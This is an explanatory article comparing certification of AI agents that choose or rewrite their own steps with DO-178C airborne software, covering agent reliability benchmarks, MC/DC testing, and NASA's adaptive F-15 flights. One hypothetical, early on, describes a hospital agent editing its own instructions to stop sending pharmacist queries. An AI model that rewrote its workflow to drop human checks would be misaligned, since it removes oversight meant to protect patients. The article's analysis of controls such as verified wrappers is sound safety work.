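# Certifying AI systems that choose or rewrite their own steps, compared with fixed-step software

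## What a certificate covers, and four ways software can change after it

Certification is a formal finding by an authority, or by a body the authority recognises, that a product meets set requirements. Aviation authorities, for example, certify aircraft and the software in them. "Approval" is broader and includes other official permissions, such as the clearances that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives to medical devices. The maker submits a defined version of the product, states its purpose, users and conditions of use, and supplies evidence such as test results, analyses and records of how the engineers worked. The authority's decision applies only to that version in that use. Approval of an infusion pump for adult wards does not cover its use on newborns, and a finding about version 2.0 of its software does not extend to version 2.1 just because the two are similar.

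The evidence and the argument linking it to a conclusion about safety are together called assurance. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a plain-language guide from the UK government's defence laboratory, describes assurance as generating confidence and stating how much there is.

Change control is the process for handling changes to a product after approval. The maker documents the proposed change, works out which of the old evidence it affects, repeats the relevant tests, and then either files the result or goes back to the authority. This process assumes that the product stays the same between changes and that somebody knows when a change happens. AI weakens both assumptions. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026) calls the FDA's software framework a poor fit for agents that reason and adapt, because the agency built it for static algorithms with well-defined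 inputs and outputs. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) makes a similar criticism of American and European medical rules, because authorities approve a frozen version but a self-evolving agent keeps changing after deployment. Software can change in several ways, however, and a rule that handles one well may miss another entirely.

### One hospital system, built three ways

A doctor might type "restart her usual antibiotic" into a hospital system that handles medication requests, and the system has to turn that into an order, a question or a refusal.

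One way to build it is as a fixed-step pipeline, in which programmers write the steps and branches in advance. An AI model reads the doctor's note and extracts the drug and the dose. Ordinary code then checks the allergy list, compares the dose with a limit and looks up the stock, and each check sends the request one of two ways. The model may misread the note, which is a hazard, but it cannot skip the allergy check.

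A step-choosing agent gets the request, a goal and a set of tools, and a language model decides at run time which tools to use, in what order, and what details to pass to them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) identifies these run-time decisions as the difference from ordinary software. The agent's code, prompts (the standing written instructions) and model stay the same throughout. For a patient with failing kidneys, the agent might fetch laboratory results before it works out a dose, while for the next patient it might message the doctor first.

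A self-rewriting agent can also make lasting changes to its own prompts, tools, code or workflow. For example, if pharmacists have approved forty of its queries about one antibiotic, the agent might add an instruction to stop sending queries about that drug. The next patient prescribed it would then go through a different procedure. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats this as an emerging concern because most agents that companies now run cannot execute code freely.

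### Four kinds of change

With the three designs side by side, four kinds of change come apart:

1. The maker releases a new version. The company adds a step to the pipeline, edits the agent's prompt or retrains the model, and ships the result.
2. The model learns in operation. Its parameters, the numbers that training sets, shift while it is in service, perhaps because every correction from a pharmacist nudges them.
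3. The code stays fixed but the agent picks a new sequence of steps. It meets a request and handles it in a way that no tester ever saw.
4. The agent rewrites its own workflow. The stored instructions or tools differ from last week's, and no employee edited them.

Change control exists to manage new releases, but even these are harder to manage with agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, that a minor edit to a prompt can alter how an agent behaves. When software learns in operation, an engineer can detect the change by comparing its parameters from different days. A regulator can therefore require a frozen model or agree in advance on which updates are allowed, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans.

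Self-rewriting also leaves a trace in the stored files, so a maker could in principle hold back each rewrite until it passes tests. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes this for agents that work on loan applications, using a system that turns the agent's adaptations back into versioned, tested and recorded changes. US banking has no template for such a scheme. According to the same paper, the guidance that US regulators issued on 17 April 2026 does not cover generative and agentic AI.

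A new sequence of steps leaves no such trace in the product, because the code, prompts, model and version number stay the same. The agent's log will record the different steps, but a rule that requires notice of any change to the product doesn't cover them. That rule might never require a report in five years of service, while the agent handles thousands of requests using sequences of steps that nobody examined.

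The EU's general product rules show how awkward this gets. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, go through the test in the European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on which market authorities rely heavily. A software change makes a "new product" when three conditions hold together:

- it modifies the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate;
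- it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk;
- somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

Nannini and colleagues worry mainly about gradual drift, as an agent's memory fills up or the way it uses tools changes. Drift has no specific date, and when one running installation starts to behave differently, it is unclear whether anybody has made it "available" again. The test is even harder to apply when an agent merely takes an unfamiliar route, because nobody has modified anything.

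A reasonable objection is that software doesn't change just by choosing a new sequence of steps. A chess program that plays a game nobody has seen before is still the same program, and an authority that approved it approved its way of choosing moves. This holds only as far as the original evidence covered how the software chooses, across the range of requests it would meet. If the evidence was just a set of sequences that happened to come out well in testing, the approval covers much less than it seems to.

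Software can also change without any action by its maker. Many products call a model that another company runs, and that company may update the model while the hospital system's own files stay identical. Rabanser and colleagues note that such updates are frequent and that each can alter an agent's reliability in ways its accuracy score does not show. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) lists underlying models, data, workflows and tools among the sources of drift, and calls for continual monitoring and predefined update procedures. A maker can avoid the problem by running its own copy of a model or contracting for a fixed version; otherwise, it may first learn of an update from its error reports.

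### Counting the paths

Three two-way branches give the pipeline at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. A reviewer can print all eight and sign each one. (Larger programs have loops and far more branches, and nobody reviews those path by path either: DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, asks for tests that exercise the code's statements and decisions, not every route through them.)

Now give the agent ten tools. It can read the patient record, the allergy list and the laboratory results, search the drug catalogue, calculate a dose, check stock, message the doctor, message the pharmacist, place an order and cancel one. Let it make between one and eight calls. There are 10 possible sequences of one call, 100 of two, 1,000 of three, and so on:

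10 + 10² + 10³ + … + 10⁸ = 111,111,110

At one minute per sequence, a reviewer working nonstop would need about 211 years. That doesn't count differences in which patient, drug and dose go into each call or in what comes back. Ten tools is also a modest number. In a benchmark of office work, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between 27 and 38 tools, depending on the line of business, and most models made around ten calls per task. With 27 tools, there are about 206 trillion possible sequences of exactly ten calls.

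Most of these sequences are pointless, such as cancelling the order eight times in a row, and a competent model will never produce them. But we can't tell from the code which ones it will produce. An agent's main loop gets an action from the model, runs the chosen tool and repeats. The loop may be only a few dozen lines long, and one successful run can execute every line. Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly tests have exercised a program, would then be 100%, but that figure would mean very little. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that traditional coverage metrics do not apply to such agents.

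So reviewers can't check the system path by path, but kinds of assurance that don't depend on listing paths still work. For example, a small piece of ordinary code in front of the tool that places orders can refuse any order that conflicts with the allergy list or exceeds the dose limit. Every sequence of steps that leads to an order then passes through this code, so the reviewer examines it only once. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "verified wrapper", and leave open which properties a wrapper can check and what should happen when it rejects the agent's output.

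A checker can verify a complete, finite plan before an agent starts, but agents on long tasks often revise their plans after a failure or a new observation. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a system that checks every revision and every protected action against the original grant of authority. For example, an administrative agent might be allowed to refund one customer, up to a set amount and within a set period. It could change its method to recover from an error, but it could not widen those limits.

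A gate can stop a forbidden order, but it cannot make the agent place an order that a patient needs or tell whether a permitted drug is the right one. Someone has to check those by examining how the agent behaves. This fits the view in *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and other safety researchers at the University of York, that autonomy requires additions to existing safety processes but does not subvert them. One addition is a statistical test in which the agent runs many times and must succeed on a set share of runs, such as at least 95%.

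### How often agents repeat a success

The usual measure is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all of eight attempts.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In August 2026, Li and colleagues tested 18 of them on 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting support, with 20 runs per task. Each run started from the same database and succeeded only if the final records showed every required effect and no others. The tasks divide as follows for four of the models.

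| Model | Average success per run | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 passed nearly half the tasks on all 20 runs. If its 66.5% average pass rate had applied equally to every task, it would have done so on only about three tasks in ten thousand. Instead, there were tasks it could do, tasks it could not, and 160 where the result of a single trial would have depended on luck. GPT-5.4 has almost the same average but about half as many tasks it can pass dependably, which is a good reason not to use the average in a safety argument. The failures are also hard to spot. Across 12 models, 67% of failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had changed some record,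 with no error in the last tool response.

Other tests have found more consistent performance. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks made of dependent software requests. The share of tasks that a model passed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, but for the frontier models this share was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average score. Five runs are a less demanding test than twenty, and the tasks differ, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that nobody should apply a consistency figure from one kind of work to another.

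*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 tasks involving aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each task per model. In 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%), the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. For most of the models, more than half of the required steps left out of failed runs were steps the model was able to take, since it had carried them out in another run.

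The Princeton study bears most directly on paths. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, five times per task on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They switched off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. They score a task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The models average between 0.55 and 0.87 on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. An agent that consistently fails can also score high, so the least accurate one, which solved 16.7% of its tasks, still scored 0.80.

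The tracker also compares the actions themselves. On a scale where 1 means identical, the mix of actions scored 0.77 to 0.90 between runs, and their sequence scored 0.58 to 0.78. Agents mostly do the same sorts of things, but in a varying sequence. In the hospital, it matters a good deal whether the allergy check comes before or after the order.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to that hospital's case. The researchers gave two small open models 50 tasks in a simulated patient-record system, five times each with identical inputs, and compared the orders the agents issued. At a common randomness setting, the larger model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26, the agent placed the order in some runs but not others. In 28, the clinical content differed, including the dose in three.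 In 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave all five runs the same result, nearly always because the agent failed every time, in different ways. With randomness almost off, the smaller model's orders varied in only 3 of 20 tasks. The researchers claim that such variation exists and that the score can miss it, but they do not claim that the rates hold for other models. There was no task in which the agent passed all five runs and its orders differed in substance.

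Switching randomness off completely doesn't always make answers identical. Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical answers every time on a machine that served one request at a time. With other traffic on the same machine, 4 of 12 test settings produced more than one answer, though the answers differed in wording, not in an order.

A ward sends twenty similar requests rather than the same one twenty times. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) comes closer to this by testing ten variants of each of 33 routine office tasks. An agent on Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78.7%, but it handled all ten variants for 40.6% of the task types.

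It is unclear how much of this would satisfy an authority. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, finds that governance documents are fairly clear about traceability and change control, but that none specifies what evidence a maker should keep on an agent's sequences of actions. A short run of successes is also weak evidence, because an agent whose true success rate is 86% will still pass twenty runs in a row about one time in twenty. *Bank-World* (2026) reports that an Opus model passed 6 of 25 banking tasks on all eight attempts, and notes that such counts predict future runs only if the attempts are independent and the configuration stays fixed. To claim with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand requests, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, on requests that resemble the real ones. The tester has to start again when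 the supplier changes the model.

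## Airborne software under DO-178C

Makers of commercial aircraft software normally follow the DO-178C standard to win approval. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in December 2011, alongside an equivalent European text, ED-12C. According to *What is DO-178C?*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells tools for this work, the revision made only modest changes to the core of its predecessor, DO-178B (1992). Most findings about DO-178B therefore still apply.

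The method suits fixed-step software very well because the maker states in advance what the software must do, then shows that it does this and nothing else. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft or engines, never software by itself, because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems.

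### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers first list the aircraft's functions and consider what would happen if each one stopped, misbehaved or acted when it should not. They sort the possible failures into five categories by severity. The worst failure that a piece of software could cause determines its design assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
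|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a crew that can no longer cope reliably | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | – | 0 | 0 |

The DO-178B counts are Rushby's, and the DO-178C counts are the ones usually given. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, shows that, among other changes, DO-178C added two objectives for files of configuration data and removed three from Level D that concerned detailed requirements and source code. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must do some of the checks.

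Rushby reconstructs the origin of the 10⁻⁹ figure. The calculation assumes 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically. If none of those 100 failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each has to be rarer than about once in 10⁹ hours. Modern fleets are far larger, but the figure is still used.

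Ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wing after touchdown to destroy its lift, illustrate the next steps. Suppose the system requirement is that they rise only on landing. Software engineers refine this into a high-level requirement that the spoilers rise when the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. Low-level requirements then specify which sensors to read, how often, and what counts as spinning. A programmer writes source code from these requirements, and a compiler turns it into executable code for the aircraft.

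Reviewers check each layer against the one above it, and the maker records the links in both directions. Following the links down confirms that every requirement has been implemented, and following them up exposes unintended functions by identifying code that no requirement justifies. Sometimes a designer has to add a requirement that doesn't come from a higher-level one, such as a rule for ignoring a flickering sensor. The maker must send these "derived" requirements back to the safety engineers, who did not consider them in the original assessment.

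Testers write their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would mostly confirm what the code already does. They then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

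### Four tests for three conditions

The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means armed, B means weight on the gear and C means wheels spinning. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

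- TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the result changes, so this pair isolates A.
- TTF and TFF isolate B.
- TFT and TFF isolate C.

Three conditions have only eight combinations, so MC/DC avoids few tests here. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests. A NASA handbook recommends MC/DC when testing every combination is impractical.

MC/DC is demanding, but it can still miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests give the same results as before and still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Yet these spoilers would rise whenever the wheels were spinning, armed or not, including during the take-off run. The test FFT (not armed, no weight on the gear, wheels spinning) exposes the error, and a tester would think of it by reading the requirement that the pilot must have armed the system. *A Practical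 Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) therefore describes structural coverage as one measure of how complete the testing is.

Rushby finds two further purposes in the rule. Tests written from requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so the rule forces developers to write detailed requirements. It also uncovers code that no test can reach. A developer who proposed a different but equally thorough testing technique could lose both benefits without noticing, because the standard does not state the intent of most of its objectives.

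### Changing approved software

After approval, the maker keeps the software under configuration control. Each release has a part number, and the maker archives enough material to rebuild the same executable from source. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on the standard, sets out further duties for software that mechanics load on the aircraft. It calls for a way to verify the part number after loading, protection against corrupt or partial loads, and a safeguard against accidentally enabling the loading function in flight.

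Change control in aviation starts with a change impact analysis, which determines how much the maker must verify again. The maker records the outcome in the certification documents. Raising the wheel speed that counts as "spinning", for instance, would mean retesting the spoiler decision and anything else that uses the same value. According to the FAA's guide, the maker also has to analyse changes outside the source code, such as a new processor or a different setting in a tool that generates code.

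Who approves the change depends on its effect. Under US rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, strength or anything else that affects airworthiness, and the maker can approve it through a procedure agreed with the FAA. A major change needs the FAA's approval, based on new evidence. In Europe, suitably approved design organisations can also approve minor changes themselves. Even a small edit can have a serious effect. For example, moving one pair of brackets in the spoiler code would endanger a take-off.

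Designated Engineering Representatives, whom the FAA approves but the companies employ, do much of the checking. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest. But these engineers know the product closely, review it at set points throughout development, and give the FAA far more reviewers than it would otherwise have.

### Where the standard already allows variation

Approved software can behave differently on different aircraft. One way to do this is with parameter data items, which are files of values, separate from the code, that change what the program does. A manufacturer might use one program for two engine models and give each model its own table of limits. According to the FAA's guide, the requirements must describe the file's structure, the attributes of each element and, where applicable, the element's value. The file has its own configuration identity, and the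 manufacturer must show that it is correct and complete.

DO-178C allows makers to verify a data file separately from the code only if tests have already shown that the code handles every file that fits the declared structure and ranges, and that it copes with files that do not. The maker also needs a procedure for recognising when new data means the code must be verified again.

Deactivated code is code that the maker has left on the aircraft but deliberately switched off in some or all configurations, such as the logic for an option that one airline did not buy. Dead code, by contrast, is there by mistake, and the maker normally has to remove it. If no approved configuration uses the deactivated code, the maker must show that it cannot run by accident. If some configuration does use it, the maker must test it in that configuration to the usual standard.

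Both features depend on someone settling the variants, or at least their limits, before the aircraft flies. When software changes a learned parameter in service, no engineer has checked the new value, and the file has no fixed content to identify. The parameter therefore differs from a parameter data item, although the two look similar and a maker might argue that they are the same.

The rules for user-modifiable software are looser, because an airline may alter it, within limits set at approval, without going back to the authority. The maker doesn't know what the airline will write, so it has to show that no permitted alteration can interfere with the rest of the system. DO-178C therefore accepts variants that nobody has examined, provided that a verified barrier keeps them from doing harm.

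### Why authorities accept evidence about the process

None of the objectives measures how often the software fails. Running the software and counting failures would be more direct, but the length of the test limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 5% gives λ = 2.996/T. A tester who has seen no failures in T hours can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/T.

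To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, T has to be three billion hours. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 of them. The inputs must resemble real flights throughout. The earlier figure of 3,000 clean runs for an agent comes from the same rule, and here too a change to the software restarts the count.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, start from a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a tester with one unit would wait 1.14 million years on average for a single failure. They also examine the obvious shortcuts:

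- *Extrapolating from bugs already fixed.* In one experimental program, removing bugs had brought the failure probability per input down from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.
- *Running several independently written versions and letting them vote.* In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Nobody could confirm independence at the required level without the centuries of testing that the method was meant to avoid.
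- *Testing faster than real time.* This helps with systems that receive inputs rarely. Even at one input an hour and a tenth of a second per test, however, the wait would be about 32 years, and something would have to judge every answer.

Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Authorities therefore look at how engineers specified, reviewed, traced and tested the software, and demand more of this work when a failure would be worse. Those demands do not in themselves show that the extra work reduces failures.

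### The Honeywell and NASA study of software that learns

Process evidence of this kind depends on engineers being able to write down what the software should do. The FAA funded a study of what happens when the software adjusts itself in flight. NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed the field, and Honeywell then analysed the standard. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch et al., 2016) reports the results, which are not FAA policy.

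The survey covered neural networks, genetic algorithms, programs that restructure themselves while running, and several kinds of adaptive flight control. Honeywell found this range too wide for a single analysis, so it picked one representative design, a flight controller that compares the aircraft's response with a model of the desired response and keeps updating its estimates of the control parameters. The new values take effect only on a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. The team added safety requirements that the parameters stay within ranges that guarantee stability and that the control error shrink to nearly zero.

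Honeywell excluded controllers that select from a fixed table of settings as speed and other conditions change, because they have only a few predetermined states and ordinary DO-178C methods can verify them. Software may therefore choose at run time if the choices are few and known. Honeywell also excluded neural networks that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. NASA's part of the study describes one that measures fuel. Its developers had to prove mathematically that it would not produce wild readings between the points they had tested.

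The team excluded genetic algorithms and self-modifying code, which seemed extremely difficult to model. Self-modifying code is the technique most similar to today's self-rewriting agents, so the study's fairly hopeful conclusions do not extend to those agents.

For the chosen controller, Honeywell went through the objectives one by one. The hard ones included these:

| What the maker must show | Why learning makes it hard |
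|---|---|
| The requirements capture the software's complete behaviour | Behaviour depends on what the controller has met in past flights |
| Code traces to requirements, with no unintended functions | Reviewers cannot easily see every behaviour that learning might produce |
| Tests have known correct results | The right output depends on a learned state that testers cannot observe |
| The software copes with normal and abnormal inputs | Testers would need to repeat the tests across all the learned states |
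| It stays within its limits on time and memory | The worst case can shift as the controller learns |
| Tests cover the structure of the code | Coverage of the code does not measure coverage of the learned values |

The underlying difficulty is that a parameter can take infinitely many values, even within a narrow range. Other objectives looked no harder than usual, including following coding standards, explaining discrepancies in test results and keeping software partitions separate. The team ran out of resources before finishing the table, which has no rows for configuration management, where a maker would have to specify which learned state the authority had approved.

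Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that makers begin with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and derive from it the properties the system must always have. Engineers should then prove those properties with mathematical models and formal methods, and rely less on testing. On the aircraft, monitors would check for parameters leaving their permitted range or for signs of instability, and hand control to a conventional fallback if they detected either. The switch needs care because a sudden jump between controllers can be dangerous.

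The plan's weak point is its fallback. A controller that adapts after serious damage may be the only thing keeping the aircraft stable, and the report acknowledges that there may then be no safe setting to return to. In that case, the argument for approval would depend entirely on analysis done beforehand.

The report correctly concludes that "no major change need be contemplated" in the regulatory framework, but engineers could not produce some of the evidence the framework would need. They had no method for dividing the learned states into a manageable number of equivalent groups or for measuring how much of the learned range they had verified. They also lacked some of the tools for proving that the final executable meets its requirements.

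### Does DO-178C forbid adaptive software?

DO-178C does not ban software that chooses or rewrites its own steps, though people sometimes say it does. EASA describes the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". An applicant may propose another, but EASA must find it equally safe and approve it for that product.

The difficulty is that the objectives assume software that does not adapt. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a preliminary study, identifies an "underlying assumption of non-adaptive software" in the standard's approach to testing against requirements. Rushby's talk slides, *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, note that DO-178B stresses determinism and predictability. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) says that civil aviation certification as a whole requires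 engineers to completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Honeywell's controller is deterministic in a narrow sense, since the same inputs and the same learned state always give the same output, but a tester who doesn't know the learned state can't predict the output from the inputs alone.

So an applicant could propose adaptive software, but would have no accepted way to meet several DO-178C objectives. As of 2016, no commercial aircraft had used the kind of controller Honeywell analysed, although NASA had flown one that learned in flight on an experimental F-15. The FAA's later AI roadmap addresses the question directly.

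A supplement to DO-178C accommodates a milder form of run-time choice. In object-oriented programs, the software may decide while running which of several routines to call. AdaCore notes that this flexibility conflicts with the requirement to demonstrate critical properties in advance. To address this, the supplement adds an objective that requires the maker to verify that one type of object can safely stand in for another. This works because the programmer has written all the candidate routines, and a reviewer can check each against the same specification. Learning controllers and agents that compose their own sequences of actions have no such list of routines to check.

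### Why does the standard seem to work?

Rushby asked this in 2011, when no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. That record worsened in 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The software did what its requirements specified, which fits another of Rushby's findings, that essentially all flight software failures come from flawed requirements and none from programming mistakes. DO-178C provides strong assurance that code matches its requirements but much weaker assurance that the requirements are right.

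Rushby suspects that part of the good record has little to do with the text of the standard. The industry investigates every accident and incident. Only a few, mostly experienced companies write the software, and Boeing and Airbus supervise them closely. New generations of aircraft come 10 or 20 years apart, which gives a slow committee time to keep up. In an earlier paper, *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), he argued that standards of this type would probably do less well in fields where innovation outruns experience.

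There is also a logical gap. The safety assessment sets tolerable failure *rates*, while the objectives are about *correctness*, and it isn't obvious why more checks for correctness should yield a lower rate. Rushby's answer draws on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others. It treats the claim for the software as one of possible perfection, meaning that it may never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. In simplified form:

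P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

More and better checks make the software less likely to be imperfect, which lowers the bound on its probability of failure. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and rely on testing to show that its probability of failure is below about 10⁻³. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so the checks must bring the probability of imperfection down to 10⁻⁹.

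Rushby doubts that they do. From known incidents, he estimates that the real failure rate of recent software is perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft also undergo extensive whole-system testing for which the makers claim no credit, and he thinks this plausibly keeps the second term below 10⁻³. On those figures, Level A work would achieve a probability of imperfection of only about 10⁻⁴. These rough estimates suggest that meeting the objectives achieves far less by itself than the official target implies.

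The same reasoning supports using simple monitors. If a complex system fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, and its monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, undetected dangerous failures will occur in at most about one in a million demands. A small monitor is also much easier to check thoroughly than the system it watches, but it can raise false alarms, which carry their own risks.

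Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one if data is not carefully collected. Rushby wanted the standard to include an explicit argument linking its objectives to safety. According to AdaCore, the DO-178C committee discussed requiring safety cases from applicants but kept changes to a minimum because DO-178B had been successful in practice.

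*Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015) set out to uncover the argument implicit in DO-178C, and a report of the same title for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) continued that work. An applicant can use such an argument to work out what a substitute for an objective would have to achieve. The argument cannot provide failure rates, and Rushby points out that the companies holding the relevant data do not publish it.

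## NASA's F-15 experiments with a controller that learned in flight

NASA had already flown an adaptive controller closely related to the one Honeywell analysed on paper. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project used one heavily modified F-15 fighter. In an early phase, which ended in April 1999 according to Tech Briefs, the aircraft carried a neural network that engineers had trained beforehand. In 2006 NASA flew a network that kept learning in the air.

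The experiments aimed to help save damaged aircraft. Pilots have landed some badly damaged aircraft, but usually because they were both very skilled and very lucky. NASA hoped a self-adjusting controller would make such landings depend less on skill and luck.

### What the network adjusted

As in Honeywell's design, the flight computers held a model of how the aircraft should respond to the stick. The controller calculated which movements of the control surfaces would produce that response, and ordinary feedback corrected the remaining error. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the network was meant to correct errors too large for this arrangement. It added a correction to the commands without any information about what had broken.

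The network had only 23 adjustable weights, divided among separate parts for pitch, roll and yaw. Each part multiplied its inputs, such as the angle of attack, by its weights and added up the results. Eighty times a second, the software changed each weight in proportion to the current error multiplied by that weight's input, with an extra term to limit the weight's growth. The software also capped the size of the weights and ignored errors inside a "dead zone", so that the network would not keep reacting to trivial ones.

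### Where learning helped and where it hurt

NASA simulated two kinds of damage. In the first, engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards responded. Canards are small surfaces ahead of the wing that normally move with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft balanced. In the second, the flight computers froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces. A pull on the stick then produced half the usual pitching force and made the aircraft roll.

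Learning reduced the loss of stability. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the measured phase margin, the extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. At the most severe canard setting NASA had flown with learning on, the margin was 17 degrees without learning and 46 degrees with it.

However, the weights kept changing when a pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and one reached its cap. Bosworth warns that the rising gain could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. To analyse the flights, he had to hold the weights at their average values, a choice he calls "somewhat arbitrary", since the real controller was different a minute later. A certifying authority would have the same trouble deciding which version of the controller its evidence applied to.

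The results with the frozen tail were much less encouraging. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that both pilots rated the undamaged aircraft 2 for holding a precise position.

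| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its position for steady flight | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from that position | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from that position | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

With the tail frozen at 2 degrees, Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish and almost back to normal. Pilot B flew with the same failure and got into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft swinging.

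Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one of the precautions, the dead zones, which engineers had set at 120% of the errors they saw on a healthy aircraft. The pitch network had learned to react to roll, which reduced one unwanted motion but distorted the roll response. Changing a single weight in the roll network would have fixed this. But formation flying consists mostly of pitch corrections, so the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation, and the roll network learned almost nothing.

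The pilots were also learning. Pilot A's rating of the first failure improved from 5 to 3 before he flew it with the network on. Pilots had begun, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not had time to get used to the damage.

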